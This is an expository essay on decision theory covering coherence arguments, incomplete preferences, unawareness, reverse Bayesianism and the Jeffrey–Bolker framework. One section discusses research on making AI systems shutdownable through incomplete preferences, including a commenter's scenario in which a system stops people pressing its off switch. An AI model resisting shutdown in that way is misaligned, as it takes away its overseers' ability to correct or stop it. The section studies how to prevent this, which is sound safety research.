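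Bales thinks a weaker claim is still defensible, that exploitation gives AI systems some push towards behaving like expected utility maximisers, mostly in situations they are likely to meet and where somebody could take advantage of them. Grace (2021) had also argued for a force in this direction in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. It is unclear how much this push would tell us about a system's behaviour, because an unrestricted utility function can fit any behaviour, as in the example of the twitching robot. A forum post, *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* (2026), uses this freedom to propose that a system's utility could depend on how it acts as well as on what it gains.

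### In defence of the theorems

Thornley's post drew a long discussion on the forum LessWrong. One commenter called the title plainly wrong. He uses "coherence theorem" loosely, for any proof that an agent who follows certain principles will have a certain property, so he thinks von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem obviously qualifies. He compared the post to an imaginary one called "There are no voting impossibility theorems". Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining ranked votes can meet a short list of reasonable conditions, and this is a theorem about voting even though the conditions don't cover every way of voting.

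Thornley replied that anyone may use the term this way, but that the argument about AI still needs the claim that violators pursue dominated strategies, which no theorem establishes. The commenter also objected that hardly anybody thinks advanced AI must satisfy the axioms perfectly, since a very powerful system could violate them in one tiny case that never comes up. That doesn't answer Thornley, who denies the weaker claim that every violator would lose out in at least one possible situation.

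They disagree more deeply about completeness, an axiom the commenter finds reasonable. He asked for a concrete case of a powerful and useful system with incomplete preferences. Another participant suggested three: a system that lacks the computing power to rank every option, one that copies human values along with their gaps, and one trained to do nothing when it detects an unfamiliar situation. The last example is doubtful, because a system that always does nothing in such situations may prefer doing nothing. The other two are plausible, but they describe possible systems and are not evidence about real ones.

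A third commenter accepted that the doctor's policy works but pointed out that it makes her preferences look complete to an observer. Once she has given up the improved A for B, she will always keep B when offered the original A, as if she preferred B. If she trades for long enough, her remembered refusals might determine most of her choices. Thornley said he was still working out his view of this.

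### Do gaps in preferences close by themselves?

The question matters in practice because Thornley wants to create such gaps deliberately. In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), he proposes training AI systems to have incomplete preferences so that they don't resist being switched off. A later paper, *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024), describes a system that has preferences between futures in which it runs for the same length of time, but none between futures of different lengths. Thornley calls this design POST-agency, for "preferences only between same-length trajectories". If the gaps tended to close, the system might start to prefer staying on.

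Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that gaps do tend to close. (Wentworth had earlier argued that they needn't, but the AI researcher Nate Soares changed his mind.) They imagine an agent as a committee of two, John and David, who share a pizza and can each veto any change of topping. These are their utilities:

| | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
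| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose that on 20 evenings out of 100 they have a mushroom pizza and somebody offers to swap it for anchovy, and on the other 80 they have anchovy and somebody offers to swap it for pepperoni. The vetoes block every swap, so over the 100 evenings John's total utility is 120 and David's is 260.

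They could agree to drop both vetoes, but then David's total would fall to 220, so they randomise. John gives up his veto, and David gives up his with probability one-quarter, in a single draw when they sign the contract. On average, this turns 20 mushroom pizzas into anchovy and 20 anchovy into pepperoni. The expected number of anchovy pizzas stays at 80, and in effect 20 mushroom pizzas become pepperoni, a change they both wanted. John's expected total rises to 140 and David's to 280. Whichever way the draw goes, a single utility function now fits the committee's choices among toppings. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with such gaps in its preferences has a reason to commit in advance to more complete ones.

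They offer this as a sketch and list several weaknesses. John and David ignore the future when they trade, but think about it carefully when they sign the contract. They also have to agree on how often each offer will come, because David would want a different probability if he expected to be holding anchovy on 95 evenings.

Thornley replies that an agent who knows which offers are coming doesn't need a contract. If John and David know that anchovy will lead to pepperoni, they can accept both trades as a single plan, without either gaining a new preference. If they don't know, they will never find out what they missed, so missing it gives them no reason to change. The argument works best when someone with foresight, such as a designer, sets the preferences of an agent that lacks it. Wentworth and Lorell mention this possibility, and add that evolution or a training process could set the preferences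 instead.

Even a designer needs to know which offers are likely. Suppose an agent has to choose between A and B, which it can't compare, and chooses A with probability p. Half the time, choosing B would have led to an offer of an improved A, so the agent misses out if it chose A. The other half of the time, choosing A would have led to an improved B, so it misses out if it chose B. Its chance of missing out is

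0.5 × p + 0.5 × (1 − p) = 0.5

whatever p is. Completing its preferences, which sets p to 0 or 1, doesn't help. If the improved A were the hidden offer 60% of the time, the designer could cut the chance to 0.4 by making the agent always choose B. But the designer can't know this without some list of future offers and their probabilities.

Petersen supports Thornley with proofs. Under his rule, the agent considers whole plans, rules out any that is worse than another available plan, and follows any of the rest. If it later faces a tie, it avoids plans that were worse than something available earlier. An agent with incomplete preferences that follows this rule never accepts a loss, or passes up a gain, that it could foresee. This holds even if chance affects the outcome, as long as the agent has probabilities for the chance events.

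Petersen denies that such an agent has completed its preferences. He imagines a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once it sets off towards the hay, we can predict that it will get there, but that doesn't mean it preferred the hay all along. In the comments, Wentworth objects that what matters for shutdown is what a system actually does. If it picks a plan at the start and then acts as if its preferences were complete, the gaps in its preferences have closed at once instead of gradually. If it happened to pick a plan in which nobody presses the off switch, it might then stop people from pressing it. Petersen's theorems don't settle this, because they show only that the agent avoids foreseeable losses, not that every plan open to it is safe.

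### When nobody can list the offers

An agent with cyclic preferences can be exploited even if she doesn't know in advance which trades she will be offered. The doctor who paid $3 to get her own drug back needed to understand only the trade in front of her, and she would have lost less if she had known what was coming. So the threat of exploitation counts against cyclic preferences even in a world the agent can't fully predict.

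The argument that an agent loses out by breaking the axioms is weaker for completeness. Thornley's proof assumed that the doctor knew which trades were coming, but she doesn't need to know if she can always keep the drug she has. Suppose her current drug isn't worse than any she has refused, and she gets an unexpected offer. If she likes the new drug less than one she refused earlier, she turns it down. She can't be giving up an improvement, because if the new drug were better than hers, hers would also be worse than the one she refused. So she never ends up with a drug worse than one she has turned down, even if she foresaw none of the offers.

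She does need to remember what she gave up. Suppose she swaps the improved A for B in the morning, and a colleague with the same preferences swaps B for the original A in the evening, not knowing what the hospital gave up. Two colleagues who both put "no change" at 0.7 could not make this mistake, because if they trade only for drugs with a higher expected utility, no series of trades can leave them with a worse drug than they started with. This advantage of complete preferences matters most for agents that forget.

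The doctor must also be able to keep the drug she has. Suppose she gives up the improved A for drug B, and the manufacturer then withdraws B. If only the original A is left, she has to choose between no drug and one that is worse than the version she gave up. But a doctor with complete preferences who preferred B to the improved A would be in the same position.

Surprise offers can take away some of an agent's freedom to choose between options it can't compare. A doctor who chose B over the improved A, thinking that choice was final, has to keep B when she is unexpectedly offered the original A, although she can't compare the two. Petersen proves that this loss of freedom has a limit. Suppose the options fall into groups, so that the agent can compare any two options in the same group but none in different groups. However many surprises arrive, the number of options among which it can still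 choose freely is at least the number of groups. He leaves the combination of surprises and chance events for later work.

Complete preferences don't help an agent find good offers that it doesn't know about. Suppose the supplier gives the improved A to anybody who orders B, but hasn't announced it. A doctor who puts "no change" at 0.7 prefers drug A to drug B, so she orders A and misses the improved version every time. A doctor who can't compare A with B might order B and get the improved A by luck. Petersen makes the same point about an agent who is indifferent between two options, and blames the missed gain on unawareness rather than incompleteness.

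A complete ranking protects an agent only while her utilities stay the same and cover every option she is offered. The doctor in the opening example preferred drug B until the follow-up records showed that half of its cures were only remissions, and then she preferred drug A. Suppose she starts with A, pays a dollar to swap it for B before reading the records, and pays another dollar to swap back afterwards. She ends up with the drug she started with and $2 less, although her preferences satisfied all four axioms before and after she read the records. A salesman who had already read the records could have planned both trades.

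## What should an agent do when it discovers a possibility it had not considered?

The doctor learned from the follow-up records that "cure" covered two different conditions, but the four axioms include no rule for rebuilding her model. Conditioning, Savage's rule for learning, doesn't provide one either, because it only moves probability among states she has already listed.

A possibility missing from an agent's list differs from one she gives probability zero. *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness* (Pram and Schipper, 2025) describes unawareness as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information. In the paper's example, somebody says that a crew digging near a railway station may or may not find an unexploded bomb from the Second World War. The statement is true whatever happens, so it carries no information, and conditioning on it changes no probabilities. But a buyer who had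 never thought of bombs will now want to know what one would cost her. Similarly, a doctor who hears that drug B may or may not cause deafness learns nothing if she had already ruled deafness out, but has to change her list if she had never thought of it.

An agent's list of possibilities can change in two ways. Dietrich (2018), in *Savage's Theorem under changing awareness*, imagines a planner choosing where to build a nuclear power plant on his island. If he has never thought of a tsunami, he has to add it to his list, which is an *expansion*. If he has thought of a tsunami but not of the direction it might come from, he has to split that possibility into several, which is a *refinement*. The follow-up records led to a refinement, because the doctor's model already contained both conditions under one name.

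### Why the standard model leaves no room for unawareness

*Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) proved that, if unawareness meets three conditions, an economist can't model the doctor's unawareness by keeping a fixed list of every state, including those she has never thought of, and limiting what she knows about them.

Let E be the event that drug B would deafen the patient. K(E) is the set of states in which the doctor knows that E holds, and U(E) is the set of states in which she is unaware of E. The symbol ¬ means "not", ⊆ means "lies within", Ω is the set of all states, and ∅ is the empty set.

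| Condition | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) and U(E) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(E)) | If she is unaware of E, she doesn't know E, and she doesn't know that she doesn't know it |
| KU introspection | K(U(E)) = ∅ | She never knows that she is unaware of E |
| AU introspection | U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) | If she is unaware of E, she is also unaware of being unaware of it |

Under these conditions, the doctor can suspect that drug B has some side effect she has never heard of, but she cannot know that deafness is the one she has missed.

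Standard models usually also assume *necessitation*, which means that the agent knows everything that is true in every state, so K(Ω) = Ω. The proof is short:

1. Suppose that in some state the doctor is unaware of E. By AU introspection, she is also unaware of U(E), the event that she is unaware of E.
2. Plausibility applies to every event, including U(E). So she doesn't know that she doesn't know that she is unaware of E.
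3. By KU introspection, she never knows that she is unaware of E. So "she doesn't know that she is unaware of E" is true in every state.
4. By step 2, she doesn't know this, even though it is true in every state. That contradicts necessitation, so there is no state in which she is unaware of E.

In symbols,

U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(Ω) = ∅

Since E could be any event, the doctor is aware of everything.

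Dropping necessitation alone doesn't solve the problem. Dekel and colleagues show that if the agent's knowledge is *monotonic*, meaning that an agent who knows E also knows everything E implies, then an agent who is unaware of anything knows nothing. Some models that drop both assumptions allow unawareness, but they violate the very mild requirement that someone who is aware of a possibility knows trivial truths about it, such as "if the drug deafens him, it deafens him". Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, nevertheless blames necessitation and proposes a revised version that leaves room for unawareness in the standard model.

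In *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, Fritz and Lederman (2015) object that the proof requires the three conditions to hold in every state. Economists often include states that they don't think could occur, in order to describe what an agent believes. For example, to model rational people who doubt each other's rationality, they have to include states in which those people are irrational. Fritz and Lederman construct a three-state model that satisfies necessitation in every state and the three conditions in the one state that represents the real situation. In that state, the agent is unaware of something.

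Fritz and Lederman also prove a new impossibility result, whose assumptions need to hold only in the real states. The first assumption is that anyone aware of "not E" is aware of E, and the second is that anyone aware of "E and F" is aware of both. In a standard model, E is the same set as "E and Ω", where Ω is the set of all states, so an agent aware of any E is aware of Ω. Since Ω is the negation of the empty set ∅, she is also aware of ∅. But ∅ is the same set as "∅ and F" for any F, so she is aware of every F. Fritz and Lederman avoid this conclusion by distinguishing three senses of "aware": attending to something, having the concepts to think of it, and being able to process it. They suggest that the second assumption fails for two of the three.

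Dekel and colleagues think the problem comes from using the same states to describe the world both as the economist sees it and as the agent sees it. If the doctor has never thought of deafness, the states she imagines don't specify whether the patient can hear. Dekel and colleagues therefore suggest adding *subjective states*, in which some claims are neither true nor false.

Savage's theorem still holds, since it applies to whatever list the agent has and doesn't involve awareness. But if the doctor's list differs from the economist's, it can also differ from the list she will have next year. A theory of discovery then has to connect her preferences on her current list with her preferences on the later one.

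### Keeping the old ratios

In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni and Vierø (2010) propose such a connection. They construct states as Karni did in the nine-state table, so a fourth outcome adds seven states to the doctor's nine, and a third drug splits each of the nine into three. They assume that she maximises expected utility before and after the discovery, and that her preferences among lotteries over the old outcomes stay the same.

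Their main axiom for new outcomes resembles Savage's P2. If two acts have the same outcomes as each other in all the new states, she ranks them as she did before she knew of those states. It follows that for any two old states s and t to which she gave positive probability,

P_new(s) / P_new(t) = P_old(s) / P_old(t)

Suppose the doctor learns that treatment can turn the illness into a milder, chronic one, which is neither a cure, nor no change, nor harm. To keep things simple, we add a single new state to her four-state table, and she gives it probability 0.1. The old states have to share the remaining 0.9, so she multiplies each of their probabilities by 0.9:

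| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | New state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | not listed |
| After | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.1 |

If she later rules out the new state, conditioning divides the old probabilities by 0.9 and restores the first row. This is why Karni and Vierø call their rule *reverse Bayesianism*.

Her old expected utilities were 0.81 for drug A and 0.80 for drug B. Let a and b be the utilities of what the two drugs would do in the new state. The expected utilities are now

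Drug A: 0.9 × 0.81 + 0.1a = 0.729 + 0.1a

Drug B: 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1b = 0.72 + 0.1b

If both drugs would lead to the chronic illness, a and b are equal and she still prefers drug A, as the axiom requires. If drug B would cure the patient in the new state, she should prefer A only if a is above 0.91.

Karni and Vierø acknowledge that their theory doesn't tell the doctor to give the new state a probability of 0.1 instead of 0.01 or 0.5. They reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't say which probabilities to start with either. That is fair, but the lack of guidance matters more in their theory. Savage's doctor makes her judgements once, before any evidence arrives, and then updates her probabilities by conditioning. A doctor who follows reverse Bayesianism must make a new judgement at every discovery, and nobody could have asked her for it in advance.

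The theory also applies to possibilities that she had considered and ruled out. She gave probability zero to "drug B changes nothing", and conditioning can't raise a probability of zero. Suppose she now learns that this happens to 10% of patients. She again scales the old probabilities by 0.9 and divides the other 0.1 among three cells of the nine-state table, according to what drug A would have done for the same patients, but reverse Bayesianism doesn't determine how much each cell gets.

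If these patients respond to drug A the way patients in general do, the three cells have probabilities of 0.06 for a cure, 0.03 for no change and 0.01 for harm. Drug A still scores 0.81, and drug B scores 0.72 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.79. But if drug A would harm all of these patients, it scores 0.729 and she should prescribe B.

In *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (2021), Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum fill this gap by assuming that the results of different acts are statistically independent. In the doctor's case, that would justify the first way of dividing the 0.1. But the assumption applies to the whole table, and the doctor's table violates it because drug A cures only patients whom drug B would also cure. They point out that the risks of catching HIV from shared needles and from unprotected sex aren't independent either, since both depend on how common the virus is. They also cite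 a criticism by Christopher Chambers and Takashi Hayashi that when the discovery is a new outcome, the theory makes no unique prediction about choices among real options. The doctor's choice illustrates why, since it depends on a and b as well as on the probability of the new state.

### When an old outcome splits

Suppose instead the doctor learns that a third of the patients cured by drug A develop kidney damage years later, while drug B has no such effect. She gives "cure with later kidney damage" a utility of 0.5.

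| | Full cure (1) | Cure with kidney damage (0.5) | No change (0.7) | Harm (0) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A as she saw it before | 0.6 | not listed | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.81 |
| Drug A now | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.71 |
| Drug B | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.80 |

She should switch to drug B. The probabilities of "no change" and harm are the same as before, because the 0.2 probability of kidney damage comes entirely from the old "cure".

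If she treated the kidney damage as an expansion, she would give it a probability of 0.2 and multiply drug A's other probabilities by 0.8. That would leave 0.48 for a full cure and give an expected utility of 0.748 instead of 0.71. So she has to know whether the new possibility is part of an old one before she can apply the rule about ratios.

Karni and Vierø's theory doesn't cover the splitting of outcomes. Dietrich allows both outcomes and states to split or to be added, and proves that an agent who satisfies six axioms follows three rules:

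| Rule | What it requires |
|---|---|
| R1 | The utilities of outcomes that the discovery doesn't affect may change only by a change of zero and unit |
| R2 | The probabilities of events that it doesn't affect change in proportion |
| R3 | Enough probabilities never change, whatever the agent becomes aware of |

R2 is reverse Bayesianism again. Dietrich interprets the fixed probabilities in R3 as objective risk. A fair coin is a natural example, since the doctor should expect it to land heads half the time no matter how many side effects she discovers. If the agent never discovers anything, the first two rules hold trivially, the third reduces to a condition that Savage's theorem already requires, and Dietrich's theorem becomes Savage's.

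The kidney example assumes that "no change" stays at 0.7 after the doctor distinguishes between kinds of cure, but R1 doesn't guarantee this. She chose that value by comparing "no change" with gambles on a cure, before she had made the distinction. The split leaves only "no change" and harm unaffected, so R1 requires only that "no change" remain better than harm. She therefore has to reconsider how "no change" compares with a full cure. Her answer won't affect her choice here, because drug A could match drug B's 0.80 only if leaving the patient ill were as good as curing him completely.

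### When the discovery is itself evidence

The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argue that becoming aware of a new possibility can be a good reason to change the relative probabilities of those you had already considered. In one of their examples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she had told you she would be working late. You conclude that they are having an affair. Then somebody suggests that they might be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which hadn't occurred to you. You now think it more likely that they are just good friends, relative to their having an affair, than you did before.

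In a medical example, a patient taking drug A has swollen ankles. The doctor believes that 10% of her patients have heart disease, and that swollen ankles occur in 90% of patients with heart disease but only 1% of the others. The odds that this patient has heart disease are therefore 0.1 × 0.9 to 0.9 × 0.01, or ten to one. A colleague then asks whether drug A could cause the swelling. The doctor had never considered this, but from what she knows about similar drugs, she guesses that the drug does this to about 9% of patients. This raises the chance of swollen ankles without heart disease from 1% to about 10%, and the odds of heart disease fall to about one to one.

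A defender of reverse Bayesianism can reply that the rule applies to states, which describe the situation in full. One old state was "heart disease", and another was "healthy heart, and ankles swollen for one of the reasons I know". The odds between these two are still ten to one. The odds of heart disease fell because the new state, "healthy heart, and ankles swollen by the drug", adds to the probability of a healthy heart.

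This reply works only if the agent can tell which descriptions pick out her old states. Another philosopher, Anna Mahtani, has an example in which the agent can't. Somebody is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin, and you believe that the tails side of every such coin shows a lion. You give heads, tails and lion a probability of 0.5 each, and have no reason to distinguish the last two. Then you become aware that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. Suppose you give a 0.1 probability to the coin landing Stonehenge up. If you preserve the ratio of heads to lion, each gets 0.45, and you now give a fair coin a 0.55 chance of landing tails. If you preserve the ratio of heads to tails, heads stays at 0.5 and lion drops to 0.4.

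The second answer is right, and a defender can get it by treating Stonehenge as a refinement of tails. But you know to do this because you know the coin is fair, and the rule about ratios doesn't contain that information. The doctor had the same problem with the kidney damage.

Sometimes a discovery also casts doubt on the evidence behind the old probabilities. Suppose the doctor took her figures for drug A from the manufacturer's reports, which didn't mention kidney damage. If the manufacturer left that out, it may also have understated how often the drug does harm. She might reasonably raise the probability of harm from 0.1 to 0.2 and lower the probability of a cure of either kind from 0.6 to 0.5. The ratio of cures to harm then falls from 6 to 2.5.

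A defender can separate this into two steps. The doctor first splits "cure" and keeps the other probabilities as they were, then conditions on the reports' omission of the damage. This works if her model already includes hypotheses about how honest the manufacturer is. If she had never questioned its honesty, she has to add those hypotheses and assign them probabilities. Valenzuela-Stookey builds one kind of evidence into the theory by letting the discovery of a new outcome rule out states the agent had thought possible. The doctor's case is harder because the omission makes some of her old states less credible without ruling them out.

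Preserving the ratios is therefore a sensible default when the discovery gives no evidence about the old states. The doctor who learned about the chronic illness had no reason to think that it changed the ratio of cures to harm, so the rule worked well for her. It worked badly for the doctor with the unreliable reports, who could recognise this only by thinking about where her figures came from.

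### Can "something else" complete the list?

An agent could try to avoid expansion by including a catch-all state, "something else happens", so that its list nominally covers every possibility. If the doctor gives the catch-all a probability of 0.1 and later discovers the chronic illness, she can split the 0.1 between that illness and whatever else she may have missed, and leave her other probabilities unchanged.

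But she also needs a utility for the catch-all. Suppose doctors have used drug B for decades and she expects no more surprises from it, while drug A is new and she gives it a 0.05 chance of doing something unlisted. If w is the utility of that unknown result, drug A scores

0.95 × 0.81 + 0.05w = 0.7695 + 0.05w

Drug B scores 0.80, so she should prescribe A only if w is above 0.61. To decide, she has to judge whether a result she can't describe would be much worse than leaving the patient as he is.

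If she knew how past drugs had surprised their users, she might estimate w as the average utility of those surprises. With w at −50, for example, drug A would score −1.73. This method is reasonable for a drug that resembles earlier ones, but less helpful for a new kind of drug or where a single disaster would outweigh everything else in the average.

"Something else" also works poorly as an outcome, because its value depends on what it turns out to be. This is an extreme case of the problem Savage's Jones had with the convertible, whose value depended on the weather. Jones could address it by asking whether he would still want the car in the rain, but the doctor can't do the same without a list of the forms that "something else" could take.

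*Do You Know What I Mean?* (Guerdjikova, Piermont and Quiggin, 2026) formalizes this in a theory of how people with different concepts translate each other's statements. For example, one person may never have imagined that oil could have a negative price, as it briefly did early in the Covid pandemic. When somebody else mentions a range of prices that includes negative ones, nothing in the first person's language is broad enough to cover it. The theory therefore adds an event, written \*, that includes everything the first person is aware of and possibly more. The first person can't divide \* any further than her existing concepts allow, and \* may have no negation.

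Karni and Vierø (2014) extend their theory to people who expect to make discoveries that they can't yet imagine. They use a person's choices to derive how likely she thinks she is to discover unknown outcomes, and what utility she assigns to those outcomes, which may not exist. This could help an economist describe a cautious doctor who avoids new drugs. It helps the doctor less, because the theory derives the utility from her choices when she needs it to decide what to choose.

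Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, assign a value to the unknown in a different kind of model. Their agent considers several *causal models*, which are sets of equations describing how each feature of a situation depends on the others. In one of their examples, a colonial governor in India offers a bounty for dead cobras. He expects a utility of −2 if he does nothing and −1 if he offers the bounty, because he thinks hunting would wipe out the cobras and leave him with only the bounty to pay. But local people start breeding cobras for the money, some escape, and his utility is −5.

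Before he acts, this governor is certain that one of the models he considers is true. Halpern and colleagues then describe an agent who suspects that all of them might be wrong. For each action, she has a probability ξ of seeing something that none of her models can explain, and she gives such a surprise a value v\*. The value of an action is then

ξ × v\* + (1 − ξ) × (the value she expects from her existing models)

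Suppose the governor thinks that the bounty has a 0.3 chance of surprising him and that doing nothing has no chance of it. If we ignore later decisions and set v\* at −5, the bounty scores 0.3 × (−5) + 0.7 × (−1) = −2.2, so he should do nothing. If v\* is −3, the bounty scores −1.6 and he should offer it. Halpern and colleagues describe v\* as the agent's best guess, but they don't explain how someone who has never thought of snake-breeding should make that guess. They also use the same v\* for every action, so a surprise from a bounty on cobras counts the same as a surprise from a survey of them.

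The agent also has to guess ξ, and a long run without surprises is weak evidence that her models are right. Halpern and colleagues imagine a tribe that performs a ritual before dawn every day because it believes the sun wouldn't rise otherwise. The sun always rises, so the tribe never sees evidence against its belief and never tests it by skipping the ritual.

In another of their examples, an agent chooses repeatedly between left and right. She considers two models: in one, right pays off 75% of the time and left 50%, and in the other, the rates are reversed. In fact, each option pays off half the time. If she keeps choosing right, she sees it pay off about half the time, so she becomes confident that left is better and switches. The same then happens with left, and she keeps switching forever. No single result is impossible under her models, so she never has to abandon them.

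### What people do with missing possibilities

People tend to give catch-all categories too little probability. In 1978, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a *fault tree*, a branching diagram of reasons a car might fail to start, and asked how often each reason would be responsible. Some participants saw a full tree, with six named causes and a branch for "all other problems". Others saw a tree with three of those causes missing. The second group's estimate for "all other problems" should have been higher by the probability of the three missing causes, but it was higher by only a small part of that amount.

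| Causes missing from the tree | "All other problems" in the full tree | What it should have been in the short tree | What participants gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting system, ignition, vandalism | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Battery, fuel system, other engine faults | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |

Experienced mechanics also failed to allow for what was missing. Everyone who drives has the concept of a dead battery, so neither group was unaware of it in the strongest sense. They didn't attend to it, and attending to a possibility is the first of Fritz and Lederman's senses of "aware". Someone who has never heard of a possibility can't recall it even with effort, so the catch-all probably works even less well for them.

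The same experiments count against reverse Bayesianism as a description of people. When the researchers split one branch of the tree into two, participants judged the two together to be more important than the single branch. Karni and Vierø's rule and Dietrich's R2 both require the parts to add up to the original. Karni and Vierø mention a rival theory by David Ahn and Haluk Ergin, in which a person's probabilities depend on how finely the possibilities are described, so the parts can add up to more than the whole.

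Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2025), in *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events*, tested reverse Bayesianism directly. An earlier version, also called *Reverse Bayesianism*, reports two pre-registered experiments in which something unforeseen happened. Participants didn't seem to expect an unknown event when it was reasonably unforeseeable. Becker and colleagues found that afterwards, participants didn't systematically deviate from the rule about ratios if the new situation still contained elements of the old one. Individuals may still have strayed from the rule in different directions.

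But when the unforeseen event could mean that the old rules no longer applied, participants eventually abandoned their old model for a completely different one. This breaks the rule about ratios, but it isn't necessarily a mistake. If the rules may have changed, earlier observations are a poorer guide to what will happen next, and Steele and Stefánsson's objection gives people a reason to revise the old ratios too.

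## Can preferences attach to events instead of complete worlds?

For a year, the doctor compared drugs by how often they led to a "cure", and then she learned that the word covered both lasting recoveries and remissions. Savage would say that "cure" had never been an outcome in the strict sense, because its value depended on whether the recovery would last, which she had left open. In 1965, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a theory that doesn't need outcomes of this kind, because people can have preferences about propositions, such as "the patient is cured", no matter how much those leave open. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved a representation theorem for it, so decision theorists call it the Jeffrey–Bolker framework.

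### Acts, states and outcomes as propositions

Jeffrey treats "I prescribe drug B", "the patient is allergic" and "the patient is cured" all as propositions. An act is a proposition that the agent can make true at will. Whether a proposition counts as a state or an outcome depends on who is deciding. Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, points out that rain is a state for a farmer but an outcome for a shaman who performs rain dances.

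The propositions form an *algebra*, which means that if A and B belong to it, so do "not A", "A and B" and "A or B". Each has a probability and a utility, which Jeffrey called its *desirability*. If A and B can't both be true, then

U(A or B) = [P(A)U(A) + P(B)U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

Suppose the doctor has prescribed drug B. She gives a full cure a probability of 0.7 and a utility of 1, and "cured but deaf" a probability of 0.1 and a utility of 0.4. The desirability of "the patient is cured" is then (0.7 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.4) / 0.8 = 0.925, which is the utility she expects given that he is cured.

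The top of the fraction adds up 0.7 and 0.04. If we write v(A) for each of these products of probability and utility, desirability is v(A)/P(A). The function v is a *signed measure*: it adds up over propositions that exclude each other, as probability does, but it can be negative. (Some web copies of *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* have lost the fraction bar, which makes the formula look like a product.)

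In his picnic example, Savage treats "a refreshing swim with friends" as an outcome. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, replies that the swimmer might get cramp and drown, so how much she wants the swim depends on how likely she thinks each is. In Jeffrey's theory, how much someone wants any proposition to be true depends on probabilities in this way.

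To evaluate an act, the doctor can split it by any list of states:

U(act) = Σ P(state, given the act) × U(act and state)

Like James Joyce's version of expected utility theory, this formula avoids Jones's mistake because it assigns a separate desirability to owning the convertible in the rain. It also lets the states depend on the act. In Bradley's example, people who buy health insurance may take less care of their health. Savage's theory requires states that buying insurance can't influence, so the buyer would have to list the genetic, environmental and other factors that connect insurance to health. In Jeffrey's theory, the buyer needs only the probability of good health if she buys insurance and the probability if she doesn't.

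Conditional probabilities also cause a problem because an act can be evidence for something it doesn't cause. Broome imagines that you and a twin who thinks like you can each act nicely or nastily. You each get 5 if you are both nice and 1 if you are both nasty. If only one of you is nasty, the nasty one gets 7 and the other gets nothing. You do better by being nasty whatever your twin does. But if you think she will act as you do with probability 0.9, your expected payoff is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 if you are nice and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6 if you are nasty.

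Most people think the formula gives the wrong advice here. Broome answers that it measures how good it would be if you acted nicely, not what you should do. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* separates the framework from the rule for choosing. Someone who thinks only an act's effects should count can keep Jeffrey's propositions and replace the conditional probabilities with probabilities of what the act would bring about.

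### What the theorem needs and what it delivers

Like Savage, Bolker starts with preferences and derives the numbers. The agent has to rank every proposition in the algebra except the impossible one, and her ranking must be complete, transitive and continuous in a technical sense. It must also satisfy two axioms, which apply to propositions that exclude each other:

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
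| Averaging | If she prefers A to B, then "A or B" ranks strictly between them. If she is indifferent between A and B, then "A or B" ranks level with both |
| Impartiality | Suppose she is indifferent between A and B, and also between "A or C" and "B or C", where C doesn't rank level with A and B. Then she is indifferent between "A or D" and "B or D" for every D |

Averaging is a much weaker condition than von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, which covers lotteries mixed in any proportion. In "A or B", each proposition keeps the probability it already has. Herrmann (2023), in *Naturalizing Decision Theory*, uses an example from Jeffrey to show how much this matters. Someone would rather receive a billion dollars than have fine weather next week, but prefers "nuclear war or fine weather" to "nuclear war or a billion dollars".

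To see why, suppose that at most one of the three will happen:

| | Probability | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 0.001 | −100 |
| Fine weather | 0.5 | 1 |
| A billion dollars | 0.000001 | 100 |

"War or fine weather" has a desirability of about 0.8, because if it is true, the outcome is almost certainly fine weather. "War or a billion dollars" has a desirability of about −99.8, because if it is true, the outcome is almost certainly war. It is sensible to prefer the first proposition to the second, but a version of independence for propositions would forbid that preference.

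The Impartiality axiom relies on a test of whether two propositions are equally probable. Suppose A and B each have a utility of 0.5, and C has a utility of 1 and a probability of 0.2. If A has a probability of 0.1 and B has 0.3, then "A or C" has a utility of 0.83 and "B or C" has a utility of 0.7, because B's higher probability gives its lower utility more weight in the average. The two results match only if A and B are equally probable, and the axiom says that the test gives the same answer whichever third proposition we use. Broome finds this unsatisfactory, because we have reason to accept the test only if we already think that people average utilities by probability. He adds that Savage's P4 is no more satisfactory.

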